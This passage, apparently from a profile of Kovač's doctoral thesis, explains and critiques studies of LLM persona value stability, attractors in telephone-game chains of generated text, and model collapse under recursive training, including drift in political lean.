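The model families ranked in roughly the same order as on the PVQ, although the differences between them almost disappeared in the stealing task. The religion task may have been easiest partly because its characters included two popes, Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama. A model needs only basic information about these people to assign them more time for prayer than it assigns to Elvis Presley.

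The researchers also checked whether a persona's expressed values predicted its donations. In the more stable models, personas that scored higher on benevolence and universalism tended to give more, and those that scored higher on power and achievement tended to give less. But these relationships were weak, and even for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct the correlation between benevolence and giving was below 0.3. All three tasks were also multiple-choice questions about imagined situations, so they are closer to another questionnaire than to what a deployed model does. The results support using stability to compare models, but they give little reason to predict a model's behavior from its PVQ scores.

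### The leaderboard

The models in the 2024 study date from 2023 and January 2024, and its ranking soon went out of date. The team has since tested newer ones for a public ranking, the Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*. These were some of the results on display in August 2026:

| Model | Rank-order stability | Fit to Schwartz's theory (CFI) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 0.813 | 0.845 |
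| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.810 | 0.707 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.809 | 0.693 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.281 | 0.467 |
| Phi-4 | 0.099 | 0.427 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.026 | 0.329 |

The scores are not directly comparable with those in the 2024 study because the Flowers Team changed the method. The team used a new population of 50 personas, started many conversations from longer Reddit texts, and in most conditions gave each persona a different topic instead of having them all discuss the same one. In some conversations, the other speaker also played a persona.

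Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which was tested in both studies, led in 2024 but scores only 0.281 here, so the higher scores of newer models are unlikely to come from an easier test. The ranking of model families has also changed. Meta's models were among the least stable in 2024 but are now close to the top, so the earlier result was about LLaMA-2 and not about Meta's models in general. Size alone does not explain the ranking either, since QwQ-32B has less than half as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as the two models above it.

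These results limit the 2024 conclusion that LLMs are poor at keeping personas distinct, since the best models now do this well across a wide range of conversations. The results do not settle the 2023 argument, because the leaderboard tests personas in conversation and leaves out changes of format such as C++, which produced the most dramatic shifts. The superposition metaphor is also loose enough to fit either outcome. A model that keeps firmly to an assigned persona is still responding to its context, since the persona is part of the prompt. The newest models on the leaderboard date from about spring 2025, so it does not cover the leading models of late 2026.

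The last column of the table concerns whether the questionnaire measures the same things in LLMs as in people. If it does, answers to questions about the same value should correlate, and the ten values should form Schwartz's circle. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how well the answers match the grouping the theory predicts, and psychologists usually consider a score above 0.90 acceptable. No model on the leaderboard reaches 0.90, and the two best scores are 0.845 and 0.777. The leading model also misses the recommended thresholds on two other measures of fit.

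Kovač suggests in the thesis that stability may be close to its maximum on this test while the gap in validity remains. Better models might close the gap, or a theory of human values may not suit LLMs. The second possibility would be more serious than the problem Kovač and colleagues identified in 2023, that a score from one context is a poor guide to others. If the theory does not fit, a model could rank its personas by "benevolence" in the same order every time, and the score might still not measure benevolence.

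## Generated text over generations, and the finished thesis

Mixtral's personas had drifted towards one neutral profile in long conversations. Kovač's next two studies tested for drift on a larger scale using iterative chains, in which the text each model generates becomes input or training data for the next.

The design comes from research on cultural evolution, which studies how culture changes as people pass it on. Researchers in this field define culture as any information people get from one another, such as beliefs, skills or stories. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the transmission chain, a controlled version of the children's game of telephone. One person receives some information and passes on their own version to a second, who does the same for a third. Changes too small to notice in one retelling can add up. Kovač gives the example of a 2008 experiment by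 Kirby, Cornish and Smith, in which an artificial language became more structured and easier to learn as people passed it on.

Some changes are random, but others go in a consistent direction. If people tend to shorten long stories and pad out short ones, stories of very different lengths will become more alike. Researchers call the form they converge on an attractor.

### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Jérémy Perez, Kovač and colleagues looked for attractors in chains of LLMs. Perez led the project, which began at a hackathon. Kovač, the second author, set up the large-scale experiments on a computing cluster.

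The team chose 20 texts by human writers that covered a wide range on four properties:

- toxicity, the probability that a text is rude or disrespectful, according to an automatic classifier
- positivity, a sentiment score from −1 to 1
- difficulty, an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, from the length of the sentences and the share of difficult words
- length in characters

The first model in a chain received one of these texts and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The next model received the same instruction and the first model's output, and so on for 50 generations. The team used six models, three instructions and five random seeds for each text, for a total of 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts. They did not train the models during the chains, so only the text changed.

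To find the attractors, the researchers took the 100 chains for each model and instruction and fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

Here $I$ is the intercept and $s$ the slope. If $s$ is between −1 and 1, repeating the calculation leads to a fixed point, which is the attractor's position. Its strength depends on how little of the initial value survives:

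$$\text{position} = \frac{I}{1-s} \qquad \text{strength} = 1-s$$

In an invented example, the slope for positivity is 0.2 and the intercept is 0.4. After 50 generations, a text that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58, and one that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.42. After another 50, the line predicts 0.516 and 0.484. Both are approaching 0.4/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The strength is 0.8 because every 50 generations remove four fifths of the remaining distance to 0.5.

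Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. This alone means little, because even a slope of 0.95 would count, and that would hardly move a text. A straight line also gives only one position, but the positivity scores of the two Llama models ended up in two separate groups, so the attractor could lie between them, where there are few texts. The team did check the method by fitting the lines to the first ten generations and comparing the predictions with the texts after 50, and judged by eye that they matched well.

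Attraction was strongest when the models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. This order is partly a matter of definition, since rephrasing a text means preserving the original. But the team also ran an experiment that varied only how much change the instruction allowed, from very minor to radical. More freedom led to stronger attractors for every property except length.

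Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties, and it quickly fell to almost zero. Length depended more on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B sometimes made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

The researchers also compared two models with the versions their developers fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the attraction for toxicity and weaken it for difficulty. Perez and colleagues suggested that this reflects human preferences, because most people dislike toxic text but disagree about how difficult a text should be.

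These results matter for testing because most benchmarks score a model on a single answer. For one of the 20 starting texts, Mistral-7B's first output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine generations Llama3-8B's texts were much less toxic. More generally, scores late in the chains usually differed significantly from those after the first step, especially when the models had more freedom than rephrasing allows.

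### Training on generated posts

Generated text published online can become training data for later models. Earlier research had shown that models trained repeatedly on generated text can lose quality and variety, which is called model collapse. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) tested whether how much they lose depends on the human text in the training data.

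Each chain began with a base model, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The team fine-tuned it on 8,000 human texts and had it generate new ones. They then added 4,000 texts to a pool, some generated and the rest fresh human texts. If a quarter were generated, for example, the pool gained 1,000 generated texts and 3,000 human ones. The team then fine-tuned a new base model on 4,000 texts from the pool, added its output and more human texts, and continued for 20 generations. Because every generation started from a fresh model, any deterioration had to come from the pool.

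The models were small, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the program chose among four of them at random in each generation. The human texts came from five datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Texts after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 100M tweets | General tweets from before GPT-3's release in June 2020 | 2 million |
| Senator tweets | Tweets by US senators in 2021 | 94,878 |
| Reddit submissions | Posts from 50 high-quality forums | 1,243,794 |
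| Webis Reddit | Posts from a collection for research on summaries | 1,458,003 |
| Wikipedia | First paragraphs of English articles | 5,603,766 |

The researchers measured semantic diversity, or how much the texts differ in meaning, and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rate their quality from 0 to 100. The rating is a rough measure. The instructions equated high quality with complex topics and advanced vocabulary, so a clear, simple post could score badly. In a check on generated stories, the model's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.52, similar to an existing automatic judge.

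For the general tweets, a synthetic share of one sixteenth caused almost no deterioration. The losses grew at one eighth and one quarter, then levelled off at about one half. Among the other datasets, the Webis Reddit posts lost both quality and diversity relative to the first generation, while the senators' tweets and the other Reddit posts lost little.

Wikipedia was unusual because its largest losses came at intermediate shares of generated text. Kovač and colleagues suspect that models learn generated text more readily because it resembles what they already tend to write. In an even mix, a model would then largely ignore the human half and learn from a small pool of generated text. The team reproduced the pattern in a toy simulation with numbers instead of text, but only when the simulated model favoured numbers that were missing from the human data. The explanation is therefore possible,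 but the simulation does not show that it applies to Wikipedia.

### Which human text holds up better

To learn what made some datasets more robust, the team divided four of them into 200 overlapping or separate clusters each. They ran two chains per cluster, one with a synthetic share of one eighth and one with a share of one quarter, for a total of 1,600 chains. They then used regressions to relate the losses to six properties of the human text. One was lexical diversity, which is variety in wording, as distinct from semantic diversity, which is variety in meaning. A thousand posts that make the same complaint in different words have high lexical diversity but low semantic diversity. Another was Gaussianity, or how closely the spread of meanings resembles a single bell-shaped cloud.

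The regressions on all the data gave these results:

| Higher value in the human text | Loss of semantic diversity | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | Larger | Larger |
| Gaussianity | Larger | Larger |
| Text length | No significant link | Larger |
| Quality | Smaller | Smaller |
| Semantic diversity | No significant link | Smaller |
| Positivity | No significant link | Smaller |

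Lexical diversity was the most consistent predictor, with a significant effect in 11 of the 18 regressions the team ran on all the data and on separate datasets. Gaussianity had a significant effect in only four.

Kovač and colleagues suggest that developers could limit deterioration by selecting high-quality data and avoiding data that varies in wording but not in meaning. But the regressions show only associations, and clusters with unusual wording may also differ in unmeasured ways. The team tested quality more directly by splitting datasets into quality levels. Higher-quality tweets lost a smaller share of their quality, but the researchers found no strong difference on Reddit. One figure caption attributes the benefit to Reddit, but the detailed results in the text show it for tweets. Filtering for quality may therefore help with only some kinds of text.

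The next experiment mixed Reddit, Twitter and Wikipedia texts in the same chains. At each generation, the model wrote all three kinds of text on request. The researchers then checked whether, for instance, the diversity of the human tweets predicted the quality of the generated Wikipedia paragraphs. Only three of the 21 significant effects crossed from one source to another. With 72 possible cross-source effects, three or four would be significant by chance at the 5% threshold, so there is little sign of any influence between sources.

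Within each source, the significant effects of quality, lexical diversity, semantic diversity and Gaussianity had the same directions as before. A caption in both the paper and the thesis states these directions backwards, but the paper's abstract, main table and conclusion agree with the table above.

Kovač and colleagues conclude that different parts of the internet may change in different ways, even if the same models train on all of them. But the experiment made it fairly easy to keep the kinds of text separate, because each request named the kind to write. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and the team fine-tuned them instead of training them from scratch. No one removed bad posts from the chains, as people online might.

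### Political lean

The team used the senators' tweets to study political drift. They split the tweets into left-wing and right-wing groups and mixed the two in five proportions, from all left to all right. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rated the lean of the generated tweets from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right).

Over the generations, neutral tweets became more common and extreme ones rarer, while the shares of moderate left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed about the same. The change in average political lean depended on the starting mixture. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing mixtures became more moderate, a moderately left-wing one moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one ended up on the left.

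Kovač and colleagues describe these as three regimes, in which bias shrinks, grows or reverses. A simpler reading, based on the attractor idea from the telephone game, is that all the mixtures move towards one point slightly left of centre. Suppose that point is 45 and each chain covers half the distance to it. A mixture at 80 moves to 62.5 and one at 20 moves to 32.5, so both become more moderate. One at 48 moves to 46.5, which increases its left-wing bias, and one at 53 moves to 49, which reverses its bias. This reading also fits a further analysis in which the researchers left out the neutral tweets and found a stronger shift to the left.

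The position of such a point would be uncertain because the ratings come from an LLM that may be politically biased. The tweets also cover only one year of US politics. But the result is a good reason to distrust general claims that training on generated text increases or reduces bias, since a study with only one starting mixture could have found either effect.

### The thesis

The two chain studies make up the last of the thesis's three main parts, each of which addresses one question:

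1. What does an AI system need to enter an existing human culture?
2. How can researchers describe the culture in a system such as an LLM?
3. How does a culture of humans and AI systems change over time?

The first part of the thesis includes The SocialAI School, and the second includes the studies of values and the leaderboard. Neither GRIMGEP nor a 2024 workshop paper by Pourcel, Carta, Kovač and Oudeyer has a chapter. The workshop paper returned to exploration, using an LLM to write reward functions for an RL agent.

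"Culture" means something different in each part of the thesis. In the first it is a form of social organisation with shared conventions and skills, in the second Kovač studies it mainly through values, and in the third it is any socially transmitted information. This makes the thesis less unified than its three questions suggest. For example, a tweet's length can count as a cultural trait in the third part, but it would not be evidence of the values studied in the second.

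The parts of the thesis share a view of how AI researchers should use psychology and the other human sciences. Kovač thinks these fields offer AI useful concepts, questions and experimental designs, because researchers in them have studied social behaviour for decades. But a person and a machine can be analogous without being equivalent, and a method that works for people may depend on assumptions that fail for AI. Kovač considers finding those failures a central scientific task, with the value questionnaires as the main example.

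In the telephone-game study, Perez and colleagues applied this caution to their method. They defined an attractor as a fixed point in the measurements, so they did not have to assume that LLMs have beliefs as people do. A related approach instead treats the end point of a chain as evidence of the participants' prior beliefs.

Kovač also discusses which values AI systems should express. Models tend to favour Western norms, and adding more languages to the training data is not enough to correct this, because a model can learn a language without learning the culture. Developers should avoid imposing one dominant set of values, but some cultural norms harm vulnerable groups. Kovač cites other researchers' proposal that AI systems should respect a broad idea of human rights while representing several value systems. Kovač thinks the right balance between pluralism and equity probably depends on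 the use. A simulation of public opinion, for instance, may need to include views that a school tutor should not promote. This leaves open who should decide for each use, and how.

Kovač defended the thesis on 5 November 2025 in Talence, next to Bordeaux. Université de Bordeaux's *Phd defense on 05-11-2025* (2025) lists both supervisors and five other researchers on the jury. The rapporteurs, who in France review a thesis before the defence, were Jan Šnajder of the University of Zagreb and Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University. The examiners were Clémentine Fourrier of Hugging Face, the company that hosts the leaderboard, Mehdi Khamassi of the CNRS, and Vered Shwartz of the University of British Columbia.

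### After the defence

The paper on recursive training appeared the same month in the proceedings of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing held in Suzhou, China, which had selected it for a talk. The paper is the most recent publication on Kovač's CV, which in May 2026 listed no job after the doctorate. The CV describes Kovač as a researcher and engineer who specialises in testing the robustness of LLMs, fine-tuning them and building agents that explore on their own.

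The lack of a listed job is weak evidence that Kovač had not taken one, because Kovač's homepage was also updated slowly. In February 2026 it still described the defence as upcoming.
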